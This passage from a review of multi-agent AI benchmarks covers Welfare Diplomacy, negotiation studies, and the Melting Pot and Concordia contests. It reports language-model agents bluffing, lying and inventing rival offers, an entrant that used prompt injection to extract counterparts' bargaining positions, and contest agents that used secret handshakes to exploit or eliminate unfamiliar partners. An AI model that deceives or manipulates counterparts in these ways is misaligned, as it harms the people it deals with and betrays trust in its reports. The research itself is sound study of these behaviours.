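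Experienced Diplomacy players expected betrayal to continue under the new rules. Mukobi and colleagues asked players on several online forums for comments before any of them had played the game. Respondents predicted more stable alliances and more agreements to disarm. But they thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would make an early agreement and keep it, and they still expected attacks near the end.

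### What changed besides the score

Mukobi and colleagues argue that Welfare Diplomacy gives agents stronger incentives to learn cooperation than the standard game does. Their experiments could not test this claim, because they did not train any agents under either scoring system. They gave existing models written instructions and let them play, so the results show how the models responded to a description of the game, not what they would learn from thousands of games in which cooperation earned a reward.

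The instructions given to the model also differed. Those for Welfare Diplomacy explained the new rules and described welfare points as investment in the welfare of a power's citizens. They warned that a player needs some military strength for defence, but added that with strong peaceful alliances "you might do well to actively disband some of your militaries". The instructions for standard Diplomacy told the model that it was an expert playing Diplomacy but gave no equivalent explanation of the rules or advice on strategy, so it had to rely on its prior knowledge of a game famous for betrayal.

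GPT-4 may therefore have played more peacefully because of the new incentives, the advice to disband, the pleasant word "welfare" or some mixture of these. The researchers prepared versions of the instructions that removed the advice or renamed the points "Oppression Points", but they ran the full set of changes only on Claude Instant 1.2, the model with the lowest welfare. Those results are a poor guide to why GPT-4 was so peaceful. When the researchers tried some of the changes on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, welfare stayed the same or fell.

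A fairer comparison would describe both scores in equally neutral language, with the same amount of explanation and no advice. Testing the claim about training would also require training two copies of the same model, one on each score. Yan and colleagues' training run on Diplomacy, which rewarded a model for capturing supply centres, could be one of the two, and the other would reward welfare points instead.

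*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao et al., 2024) made this kind of comparison in a smaller game, training language models on the same negotiation task with cooperative, competitive or mixed objectives. Welfare Diplomacy still lacks an equivalent experiment.

The 2023 results are fairly strong evidence that changing the score and instructions together can make the same model much less aggressive on the same board, though they provide little evidence about how much of the change came from the score alone. The case for training on Welfare Diplomacy rests mostly on the theory, which gives good reason to expect different incentives but does not show what agents would learn.

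### Later games with newer models

Later researchers have used Welfare Diplomacy with newer models, but for other purposes. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) uses it to study how translation errors affect cooperation. Seven copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B played four-year games, five for each setup. They achieved higher Nash welfare when they could exchange meaningful messages than when they could send nothing or only greetings with random numbers. This result from a much newer model supports the earlier finding that communication helps.

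In some games, four powers wrote in English and the other three in German, French or Arabic, and a separate model translated between them. Welfare stayed fairly stable, while failed orders and clashes between units varied more. The translators sometimes turned "disarmament" into "armament", and games with more of these errors tended to have more clashes (correlation 0.34). Mohammed and colleagues caution that such correlations do not show that the errors caused the clashes.

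These games cannot settle the questions left open in 2023. Mohammed and colleagues reused the original rules text, including the advice about disbanding, and did not add an exploiter or compare the results with standard Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues tested newer models on the standard game but not on the welfare version, and their instructions encouraged expansion. Comparing the two studies therefore would not separate the effects of the score from those of different models and prompts.

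The purpose of the new score can easily get lost when another benchmark reuses the prompts. *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) takes its Diplomacy prompts from Mukobi and colleagues, but describes the game as one of territorial expansion through "negotiations, alliances, and betrayals". It also combines results from different games. Its social reasoning score, for example, mixes Diplomacy with Werewolf, in which some players must hide their identity. GPT-4o scored 83.27 on this measure, but that number does not show whether it kept the peace or how much welfare its group achieved.

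Current models may also be less peaceful than GPT-4 was in 2023. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of social dilemmas, found that recent models consistently defect when they play only once. Welfare Diplomacy gives players many game years to talk and retaliate, so the same models might behave differently there. But a model inclined to defect could still take advantage of a disarmed neighbour, much as the exploiter did.

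## Negotiation games: joint gains, private gains and bluffing

An agent can do well at Diplomacy through good tactics even if it negotiates badly. Negotiation games usually have no armies to move, so the result depends on what the players say and offer. Most are mixed-motive games, because both players prefer a reasonable deal to no deal, but each wants the deal that suits it best.

### Dividing six items

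In multi-issue bargaining, players settle several things at once and may value them differently. Suppose Mia and Leo must divide two books, two hats and two balls. Each knows only their own values, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

| | Each book | Each hat | Each ball | All six items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mia's points | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Leo's points | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Mia and Leo could each take one of every item, for 5 points each. But Mia would then have a ball that is worthless to her, and Leo would have a book that she values four times as much as he does. If Mia takes both books and Leo takes the rest, each gets 8 points. Their total of 16 is the highest possible. Some other divisions also reach 16, because a hat is worth the same to both players, but this one has the highest product of the two scores.

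To find such a deal, each has to work out what the other wants, and the easiest way is to tell each other. But Mia has a reason to hide her values. She can start by asking for the balls as well as the books. When Leo objects, she gives up the balls, which are worth nothing to her, and asks for both hats in return. If Leo accepts this as a fair exchange, Mia gets 10 points and he gets 6.

| Deal | Mia | Leo | Sum | Product |
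|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Best joint deal | 8 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Successful bluff | 10 | 6 | 16 | 60 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who looked only at the sum would not notice this bluff. Other bluffs waste points. If Leo believes that Mia wants the balls, he might offer her one along with both books. She would still get 8, but he would get only 5. Or he might find her demands unreasonable and walk away.

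### How the score changes the winner

Suppose three agents take Mia's place in many games. The splitter always proposes one of each item, and its partners always accept. The trader gets the 8–8 deal in 90% of its games and no deal in the rest. The bluffer gets the 10–6 deal in 75% of its games, and its partners walk away in the rest.

| Agent | Own points | Joint points | Agreement rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
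| Splitter | 5.0 | 10.0 | **100%** |
| Trader | 7.2 | **14.4** | 90% |
| Bluffer | **7.5** | 12.0 | 75% |

A developer who selects agents by their own points would keep the bluffer, although the trader and its partners together earn 2.4 points more than the bluffer and its partners.

Agreement rate is a poor measure by itself, because an agent can reach 100% by accepting anything. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, had 13 language models haggle over a price with a program whose limits and strategy the researchers controlled. They split each model's result into two factors:

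average share of the gains = agreement rate × average share when there is a deal.

The strongest models almost always closed a deal when a good one was possible, but they differed in how much they got from it. In games where no price could benefit both sides, the researchers counted any agreement as a failure.

Researchers can also change the players' rewards. Liao and colleagues used the reward X + λY, where X is a player's own points, Y is the partner's, and λ lies between −1 and 1. If λ is 1, Mia's reward is 16 with or without the bluff, so she has no reason to bluff. If λ is 0, the bluff raises her reward from 8 to 10, and if λ is −1, from 0 to 4.

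The researchers trained GPT-3.5 repeatedly on its own above-average games. With λ at 0, its average score in games with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, and with λ at 1, from 4.6 to 11.6. With λ at −1, it did not improve against other opponents. Most of the gains came from following the rules and reaching agreement, and the training did not seem to teach negotiating tactics. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how λ affects bluffing.

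### Deal or No Deal?

The books, hats and balls come from an early attempt to train agents to negotiate in ordinary English. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people recruited online. Each pair divided five to seven items, whose total value to each player was 10.

The researchers first trained a program to imitate the human negotiators, but it compromised too readily. To make it pursue points, they tried reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitator. When both sides learned, their messages drifted away from human language. They also tried planning, in which the agent generated 10 candidates before each message, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average result.

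The agents then negotiated with people. The first two columns count a failed negotiation as 0.

| Agent | Own points | Partner's points | Agreement rate | Own points per deal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both methods | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The agent that used both methods was the only one to outscore its human partners, and it got the most points from the deals it closed. But it averaged slightly fewer points than the imitator because many of its negotiations failed. It tended to repeat the same demand, and people often preferred getting nothing to giving in. The imitator gave in much more readily and reached a deal with this agent 94.4% of the time, so an agent that practises against it has little reason to learn when to stop pushing.

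Lewis and colleagues also found many cases in which an agent showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later "compromised" by giving it up. In their example, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and one ball were worth nothing. The agent offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for only the hats. The person agreed, and the agent won 10 points to 6.

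This well-known example of agents learning to deceive is weaker than it sounds. The person valued each hat at only 2 points, so the final deal had the highest possible sum and product of scores, and an honest agent could have asked for it from the start. The agent also never said it valued the books, and may simply have opened with a large demand. Lewis and colleagues did not count how often the tactic appeared or measure whether it raised scores. Still, they had not designed the agents to feign interest, and they describe the human negotiators as generally honest, so the pursuit of points is a plausible cause of the tactic.

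### Warmth and dominance

In a competition run by MIT researchers, 253 entrants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, describe about 120,000 negotiations over a tenancy, a job offer and the price of a chair. The organisers measured how much value each agent claimed for itself, how much the pair created, how the other side felt about the negotiation, and how quickly they agreed.

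Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions, they also earned more points overall. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones. Dominant agents earned more from their deals, but they and their counterparts created less value together.

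Comparing only completed deals may be unfair to warm agents, because they may close difficult negotiations that a cold agent would lose, and such deals could easily be worth less. Entrants also chose their own instructions, so the warm ones may have been better written in other ways. These results are good evidence that a higher agreement rate can come with lower value per deal, but weaker evidence that warmth itself caused the difference.

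The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, planting text that another model treats as an instruction, to make counterparts reveal their bargaining positions. It would have won if the organisers had scored only value claimed, but it lost overall because it ranked in the bottom 4% for counterpart satisfaction. The best all-round agent worked out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed.

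### Concealing a limit, bluffing and lying

A buyer who would pay up to $100 for a bicycle can conceal this limit by not mentioning it. The buyer is bluffing if they offer $60 and threaten to leave while prepared to pay more, and lying if they say that another shop sells the same bicycle for $50 when no such shop exists. Some models in *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) invented alternatives of this kind. A bluff can also be a lie, since "this is my final offer" may be a false statement about the buyer's own plans.

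Untrained models often fail to conceal private information such as their budget. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method called SocialRL and applies it to a small model, Qwen3-4B, in six negotiation tasks. Before training, the model revealed its budget or the most it would pay in 62% of its opening messages in Marketplace, a buying task. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same weakness.

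SocialRL rewards the model only for the result it gets for the person it represents. For a buyer who pays a price p, the reward is

(p_max − p) / (p_max − p_min),

where p_min is the best price for the buyer in the bargaining range and p_max is the worst. After training, the Marketplace buyer almost never revealed its limit, and its average opening offer fell from 96% to 36% of that limit.

Training on Craigslist, a task based on online advertisements, also taught the model to make things up. After the model was first trained to imitate example negotiations, the share of the buyer's messages that mentioned its private target price fell from 52.7% to 1.0%, while the share that cited market prices or similar items rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The task provides no information about other prices, so the model invented some of these comparisons. Reinforcement learning then led it to open with lower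 offers and call an offer final more often. Hua and colleagues treat the invented prices as a limitation. The examples probably introduced them, but the reward depended only on the final price and so did not penalize them.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) directly tested whether rewarding profit makes agents less honest. Pairs of models haggled over cheap goods such as a bag of rice. In some games, one player knew both sides' limits and the other knew only a range. GPT-5.2 then rated the informed player's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 misleading but technically true claims, 2 withholding information without lying, and 4 full helpfulness even against its own interest.

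Before further training, informed players from all five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Yet their dishonesty did not seem to help them, because the uninformed player usually got the larger share of the gains, the opposite of what standard bargaining theory predicts.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit. Trained buyers moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the available gains, and their honesty rating fell by 0.35 points. Trained sellers' honesty ratings fell by up to 0.72 points, and one version sold at an average price above the buyer's limit. When a single model learned both roles by playing itself, it closed fewer deals and the players' total gains fell by up to 14% of what was available.

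Prices shifted substantially without any reward for deception. The honesty ratings are less certain because they depend on one model's judgment. In one example from the self-play training, the messages stayed bland while the offers became more extreme, so the lower ratings may partly reflect hard bargaining rather than dishonesty. The experiments also trained only one small model.

### Which negotiating skills transfer

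Hua and colleagues tested each trained model on all six of their tasks. Craigslist and Marketplace involve haggling over one price, Job Interview covers five terms of employment, and Calendar involves choosing a meeting time. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Trained on | Craigslist score | Marketplace score | Job Interview score | Calendar score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.318 | 0.174 | 0.479 | 0.301 |
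| Craigslist | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.447 | 0.266 |
| Marketplace | 0.502 | 0.838 | 0.371 | 0.268 |
| Job Interview | 0.328 | 0.161 | 0.594 | 0.373 |
| Calendar | 0.167 | 0.172 | 0.311 | 0.540 |

The two price tasks helped each other far more than any other pair did. Training on Calendar made the model much worse at Craigslist and Job Interview. The other two tasks, Deal or No Deal and a similar game about dividing camping supplies, improved each other only slightly, by amounts small enough to be noise. Training on Job Interview helped with both a little more than they helped each other.

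Reinforcement learning may explain only part of the strongest transfer result. After only imitating Craigslist examples, the model already scored 0.444 on Marketplace, close to the 0.491 it scored after full training. Much of what transferred was probably a basic haggling routine of hiding one's limit, starting low and conceding slowly. This routine is useful whenever price is the only issue, but it doesn't help an agent discover that its partner cares more about holidays than salary.

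### Cooperate to Compete

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a negotiation board game based on Risk, with a simpler setting than Diplomacy. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret pair of regions to capture, and the first to capture both wins. Players can negotiate in private and send troops to help each other, but nothing enforces their promises, so alliances form and break much as they do in Diplomacy.

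The researchers ran over 1,100 games, including 82 in which one person faced three language models. The people won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22.0% for a mixed group of models playing from the same positions. People closed fewer deals and made far fewer promises of military help (0.06 per deal, compared with 0.38 for the models).

People kept 65.4% of their agreements, a clearly lower share than the 77.7% kept by Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models. The mixed group kept 70.2%, but the difference between that group and people could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). O'Neill and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe people as significantly less reliable than the models.

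The researchers then added a short instruction to one model's prompt and ran 162 games with each version of the prompt. GPT-5.2 read the messages and the model's private reasoning and judged whether the model had been deceptive.

| Added instruction | Win rate | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 22.2% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Make ambitious demands | 30.9% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
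| Ask for troops | 30.9% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

Encouraging deception gave the highest win rate, but it led the other two instructions by only about three games. Telling the model to ask for troops raised the win rate nearly as much, with almost no extra deception. Negotiation itself mattered, since a model that could not negotiate won only 12.3% of its games. The opponents were all language models, which usually accepted the first proposal, so the instructions might work less well against people.

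### Is bargaining skill a form of manipulation?

Hua and colleagues defend tough bargaining as part of serving a client. Someone who sends an agent to buy a car does not want it to reveal their budget or give in at the first objection. Keeping a limit private does not give the seller a false belief, and the seller knows that buyers do it. Much of bargaining skill also helps both sides. Mia and Leo each gain 3 points by moving from the even split to the best joint deal, and the best all-round agent in the MIT competition was good at finding such trades.

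The opposing view is that these skills are hard to separate in practice when the score counts only an agent's own gains. In Zhu, Cui and colleagues' *PieArena* (2026), language models negotiated cases adapted from business-school courses, and those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, training agents for profit made them better at bargaining but also less honest, which a developer who looked only at profits would not notice.

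In *PieArena*, lying was weakly linked to success. Lying more relative to an opponent, by one standard deviation, was associated with a gain of only about 1.9 percentage points in a model's share. Grok 4 negotiated competitively with a lie rate of 11.3%, compared with 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model can therefore bargain well without lying often, even if lying sometimes helps.

The kind of game seems to make a large difference to how often models lie. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% in cases with several issues and 50.4% in the case about price alone, while o4-mini-high's rates were 6.4% and 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators who can discuss only price rely on claims the other side cannot check, such as costs or rival offers. There was only one price case, so something else about it could be the cause. But their explanation fits the payoffs, because once a deal on price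 alone is certain, each side can gain only at the other's expense.

Only some of the ways to raise a bargaining score can fairly be called manipulation. An agent can conceal its limit or trade concessions without deceiving anyone, but inventing a rival offer is deception. Bluffs are harder to classify, because whether they count as manipulation depends partly on what both sides accept as normal. Most of these negotiations were single encounters, so an agent that lied lost no future deals. A game in which the same partners met again and remembered false claims would better test whether honest bargaining can succeed.

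## Melting Pot and Concordia: many social dilemmas and unfamiliar partners

An agent can learn habits that suit one negotiation game or one kitchen without getting any better at dealing with others. A suite that uses one scoring procedure across many games makes such narrow learning harder. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents a suite of more than 50 games and 250 tests for reinforcement-learning agents. Some of the games are zero-sum and some, including the Overcooked kitchens, are common-interest, but most are mixed-motive. Many of the mixed-motive games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone loses if they all do.

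### Familiar worlds, unfamiliar partners

Agapiou and colleagues call the physical part of a game its substrate, which includes the map, the objects and the rules for how things move and grow. Researchers can train agents on a substrate for as long as they like and by any method. The agents they submit are the focal population. In a test, these agents play alongside a background population of programs they have never encountered. A scenario combines a substrate with a particular background population and a fixed number of players from each population.

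The agents never train with these partners, so they cannot score well by memorising the partners' habits. They already know the map, so the partners are the main novelty. But a new partner can also lead an agent into situations it has never seen, as happened in Overcooked, so the test does not fully separate adapting to new partners from handling new situations.

Focal agents are the majority in "resident" scenarios, which test whether they still cooperate when a few strangers are present. In "visitor" scenarios they are the minority and may have to adapt to the other players' conventions.

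The main score is the average reward of the focal agents,

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m) / m,

where m is the number of focal agents. The background players' rewards do not count. Agapiou and colleagues wanted one measure for the whole suite, and the total reward of all players would not work because it is always zero in a zero-sum game. They suggest the background players' average reward as a secondary measure, since it may indicate how an agent would affect people.

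### Who cleans the river?

In a substrate called Clean Up, seven players earn a point for each apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard beside a river. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, which slows the growth of the apples and eventually stops it. Players can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard first. Everyone benefits from a clean river, but each player would rather eat while somebody else cleans. Players can also zap one another, which removes the target for 50 steps.

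The best strategy for the focal agents depends on their company.

| Focal players | Background players | How the background players behave | What scores well |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Spend much of their time cleaning, whatever the others do | Eat and never clean |
| 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | Do all the cleaning, preferably together |
| 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least two others are cleaning | Have at least two agents clean some of the time |
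| 2 | 5 | Clean when enough others are cleaning | Help to start the cleaning, then eat |

An agent that only eats gets an excellent score among the four altruists. It doesn't reduce the group's total, because the altruists rarely eat and would clean anyway. With the three free-riders, who don't help clean the river, the same agent lets the orchard die. An agent that always cleans would look generous with the free-riders and wasteful with the altruists.

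A more flexible agent could clean only when nobody else will. The same strategy would look cooperative in the second scenario and exploitative in the fourth.

The Coins substrate rewards exploitation more directly. Two players each have a colour and collect coins of both colours. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. An agent does best by leaving its partner's coins alone if the partner will stop cooperating after losing a few, but by taking every coin it can if the partner always cooperates. It gains from doing so even though each of the partner's coins it takes lowers the pair's total by 1. To score highest, an agent therefore has to work out which partners will retaliate and exploit those that won't.

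Agapiou and colleagues trained several standard learning agents, including "prosocial" versions that shared their rewards during training. The prosocial versions did worse on average, but in Clean Up only they did significantly better than random moves. None of the agents learned to cooperate in Coins.

The published Coins scores nevertheless look good. The researchers rescaled each result so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1. In Coins, an agent making random moves did extremely badly. Suppose it got −200, the best agent got 20, and an agent that stole every coin it could got 0. The stealing agent's rescaled score would be 200/220, or 0.91. Averaging such scores over a suite can therefore hide a complete failure to cooperate.

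### How teams won the 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) reports on a competition meant to encourage agents that achieve their goals in ways that also promote social welfare. It used four substrates: Clean Up, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a berry-growing game, and Territory, in which players claim land and can kill one another. Teams practised on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked the teams by average focal reward on 51 held-out ones. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best published baseline.

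The winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents began Territory with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They treated a neighbour as an outsider if it did not perform the same sequence, much as some Overcooked agents used a misplaced plate to detect strangers. They then tried to take the outsider's land and zap it when it came within reach. In one game that Trivedi and colleagues illustrate, two focal agents killed the only background player and divided the territory between them.

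Some Clean Up agents used a gentler strategy to increase their own reward. They lined up at particular places to recognise their own side, then cleaned the river long enough to get a background player to join in. After that, they left the cleaning to the background player and spent their time eating apples.

Teams with high focal rewards often left the background players badly off, especially teams that had written their agents' rules by hand. Keeping the background players secret could not prevent this, because an agent only needs to know its own side's signal to recognise a stranger. A secret handshake therefore generalises very well to new partners.

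The contest also failed to select only generalists, since the top two teams did extremely well on a few substrates and very badly on others. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams on each substrate separately, made the final scenarios more different from the practice ones, and used several measures of social welfare.

### Social dilemmas in ordinary language

The next contest used Concordia, software for running simulated societies of language-model agents. Each agent writes the action it will attempt in ordinary English. A separate language model, the Game Master, determines what happens and writes what the players observe. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which took place in late 2024, and its five substrates.

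| Substrate | The players' problem |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs, one of which may be closed |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants have to agree on prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers can win higher wages if enough of them strike, but strikers lose their pay |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt |
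| State Formation | Two villages negotiate a defence against raiders, and their elders need the villagers' support |

All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. They competed on scaffolding, the code that determines what the model remembers and which questions it answers before acting. The organisers tested the agents in 14 held-out scenarios, where focal agents were again sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority.

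Smith and colleagues' general protocol scores an agent by the share of players who end up cooperating with one another. In the contest itself, they report, scores were based on individual returns, which a language model assigned after judging the outcome. They argue that the two measures go together because they chose scenarios in which an agent does well by finding mutual gains. But they also included some uncooperative partners and say the tests offered many chances to exploit irrational behaviour. At least one entrant aimed to do this with an agent called "peace_agent", which was described as manipulating its opponents' reasoning by repeating and altering what they had said.

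The organisers ranked agents by Elo, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. The five best entries and a simple baseline, the "rational agent", then played together in a final.

| Agent | First-round Elo | First-round place | Final Elo | Final place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| megamind | 1588 | 1 | 1433 | 6 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 2 | 1538 | 2 |
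| super_agent | 1566 | 3 | 1476 | 4 |
| cgcal | 1564 | 4 | 1561 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 5 | 1533 | 3 |
| rational_agent | 1477 | 16 | 1459 | 5 |

The first-round leader, megamind, chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, but came last when those opponents were other finalists. The winner, cgcal, looked for common ground between the other players while keeping its own profit in mind. The contest did not test whether this result arose because looking for common ground may work better with capable partners.

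The first-round order was also fragile. Under the standard Elo formula, megamind's 24-point lead over cgcal means megamind would win only about 53% of their encounters. When Smith and colleagues reanalysed the first-round results with four other ranking methods, cgcal's place ranged from second to thirteenth. In the final, every method put cgcal first, but three of them put megamind fourth instead of last. The final is therefore fairly good evidence that cgcal did best in that group. It also suggests that results with one set of partners are a poor basis for choosing an agent.

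In absolute terms, agents scored modestly, averaging 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest score theoretically possible. Only five did clearly better than the rational agent. Several teams reported much higher scores during development, which suggests they had fitted their agents to the public scenarios. In the logs, agents lost track of their goals or acted against their intended strategy. Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

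### From scores to abilities

Before the contest, the organisers tagged each substrate with the skills they expected it to require. An agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for each of these tags: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Smith and colleagues then used a method called Measurement Layouts to estimate each agent's abilities. In the version that the organisers of the earlier Melting Pot contest used, the expected score is roughly

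σ(θ₁ − d₁) × σ(θ₂ − d₂) × …,

where θ₁ is the agent's first ability, d₁ is how much of it the scenario demands, and σ is again an S-shaped curve. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one missing ability can ruin the score however strong the others are. The researchers know the demands and the scores, and work backwards to the abilities that best explain them. If an agent does badly mainly where a scenario demands persuasion, the method infers that it is bad at persuasion.

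This method showed that persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from the rational agent, and that the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The same kind of analysis showed that the overall winner of the Melting Pot contest was among the weakest teams at the Prisoner's Dilemma, a weakness that was not visible in its average score.

The Concordia estimates are uncertain because the tags overlap heavily with the games. Every substrate except Haggling has the persuasion tag, so an apparent weakness at persuasion could come from any other difference between Haggling and the other substrates. The coordination tag appears only in Pub Coordination, and the tag for following conventions appears only in Reality Show. For some agents, the method predicted held-out scores worse than guessing the agent's average. The profiles are useful for deciding what to test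 next, but they are weak evidence that agents have these separate abilities.

### Alike in competition, different in cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 language models from seven developers on 38 small games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this in advance. The models scored similarly on coordination, succeeding in 62–85% of rounds, and on a competitiveness index, ranging from 0.28 to 0.38. But in ten games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

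Affonso suggests that models learn competitive reasoning from similar texts and get their cooperative habits from each developer's later training, but did not test this by changing the training. Part of the contrast may also come from the games, since a competitive game often has one strong way to play, while a repeated dilemma leaves more room for different styles.

Cooperation varied widely among OpenAI's models, from 1.5% to 53.7%, and among Google's, from 8.3% to 56.8%, while Anthropic's four largest models all fell between 69.0% and 71.5%. Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation, but knowing that a model came from OpenAI or Google does little to predict how cooperative it was.

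The headline comparison also combines two different experiments. In the first, sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves, and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which repeats its partner's last move. Each pairing played each game five times. In the second, the nine larger and mostly newer models, including Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, once each per game.

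Each cell has only one trial, so a single unusual match can determine how a model seems to treat a particular opponent. Averages over many opponents are steadier. Opus 4.6's cooperation rate comes from 72 trials and has a 95% confidence interval of about 64–79%. The experiment provides no evidence about how the nine larger models would treat one another or copies of themselves.

The two groups also met different partners, a problem that more trials would not solve. The third column below gives the share of previous rounds in which a model's partners had cooperated, calculated from Affonso's counts.

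| Model | Overall cooperation | Partners' cooperation | Cooperation after partner cooperated | Cooperation after partner defected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 72% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 50% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 31% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated even when its partner just had, so different partners cannot explain most of its gap with Opus. They could explain more of the gap between the two Claude models. After the first round, Opus cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku about 37%. If Opus's partners had cooperated half the time, as Haiku's did, and Opus had responded at the same rates, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time, the average of its 92.8% rate after a partner cooperated and its 4.5% rate after a partner defected. The gap would have shrunk from 31 points to 12.

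This correction is rough, because a model's own behaviour affects whether its partners cooperate. Still, it casts doubt on Affonso's suggestion that cooperation grows with capability among Anthropic's models, since much of the apparent growth could come from the larger models having had more cooperative partners.

Comparisons among the sixteen cheaper models are more reliable, because they faced largely the same opponents. Cooperation can evidently change a lot from one of a developer's models to the next. It fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

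An average cooperation rate also doesn't show when a model stops cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time overall and in 54% of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. This pattern resembles that of the Diplomacy agent that kept its contracts until late in the game. Opus 4.6, by contrast, still cooperated in 57% of tenth rounds.

### Doing well with strangers or doing well by them

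Suppose three visitors join four residents in Clean Up. One team of visitors earns 40 points each and leaves the residents with 10 each. Another team earns 35 each and leaves the residents with 25 each. The focal score is higher for the first team, 40 to 35, although visitors and residents together earn 160 points with the first team and 205 with the second. Both teams may have adapted equally well to unfamiliar partners, but the second left those partners much better off.

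Scoring agents by their own rewards has a reasonable justification. An agent that cleans all day for free-riders may raise the group's total, but few people would want it to represent them. The focal score penalises such an agent for letting others take advantage of it. However, it also rewards an agent for taking advantage of others, and the average counts points gained at a partner's expense the same as points gained by cooperation.

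The focal score also doesn't measure how agents divide their rewards. In one version of Commons Harvest, apples stop growing back if players strip a patch bare, and an agent can protect a patch by guarding it and zapping intruders. Agents that took turns might get as many apples and share them more equally. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that their score would not reward agents for learning to take turns.

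Other measures can reveal these differences. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds three measures to total reward in Clean Up and Harvest: how equal the agents' rewards are, how much total work they do for the public good, and how evenly they share that work. The last measure would show when one agent in a group does all the cleaning.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) takes a similar approach to broken promises. It compares a measure of group welfare, S, when a player does what it announced and when it does something else:

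S(actual action, others' announced actions) − S(everyone's announced actions).

In a public-goods game, S is the total contribution. A player who promises to give 5 but gives 2 makes the total 3 lower than promised, while one who gives 8 makes it 3 higher. Both broke their word, but only the first hurt the group. To score games this way, researchers would have to choose a suitable S for each one, which would be a lot of work for a suite of more than 50.

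A simpler addition to Melting Pot would be to rerun each scenario with more background players in place of the focal agents. If the original background players earn more in the rerun, the focal agents made them worse off, however well the focal agents scored.

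## Whether behaviour learned in games carries over

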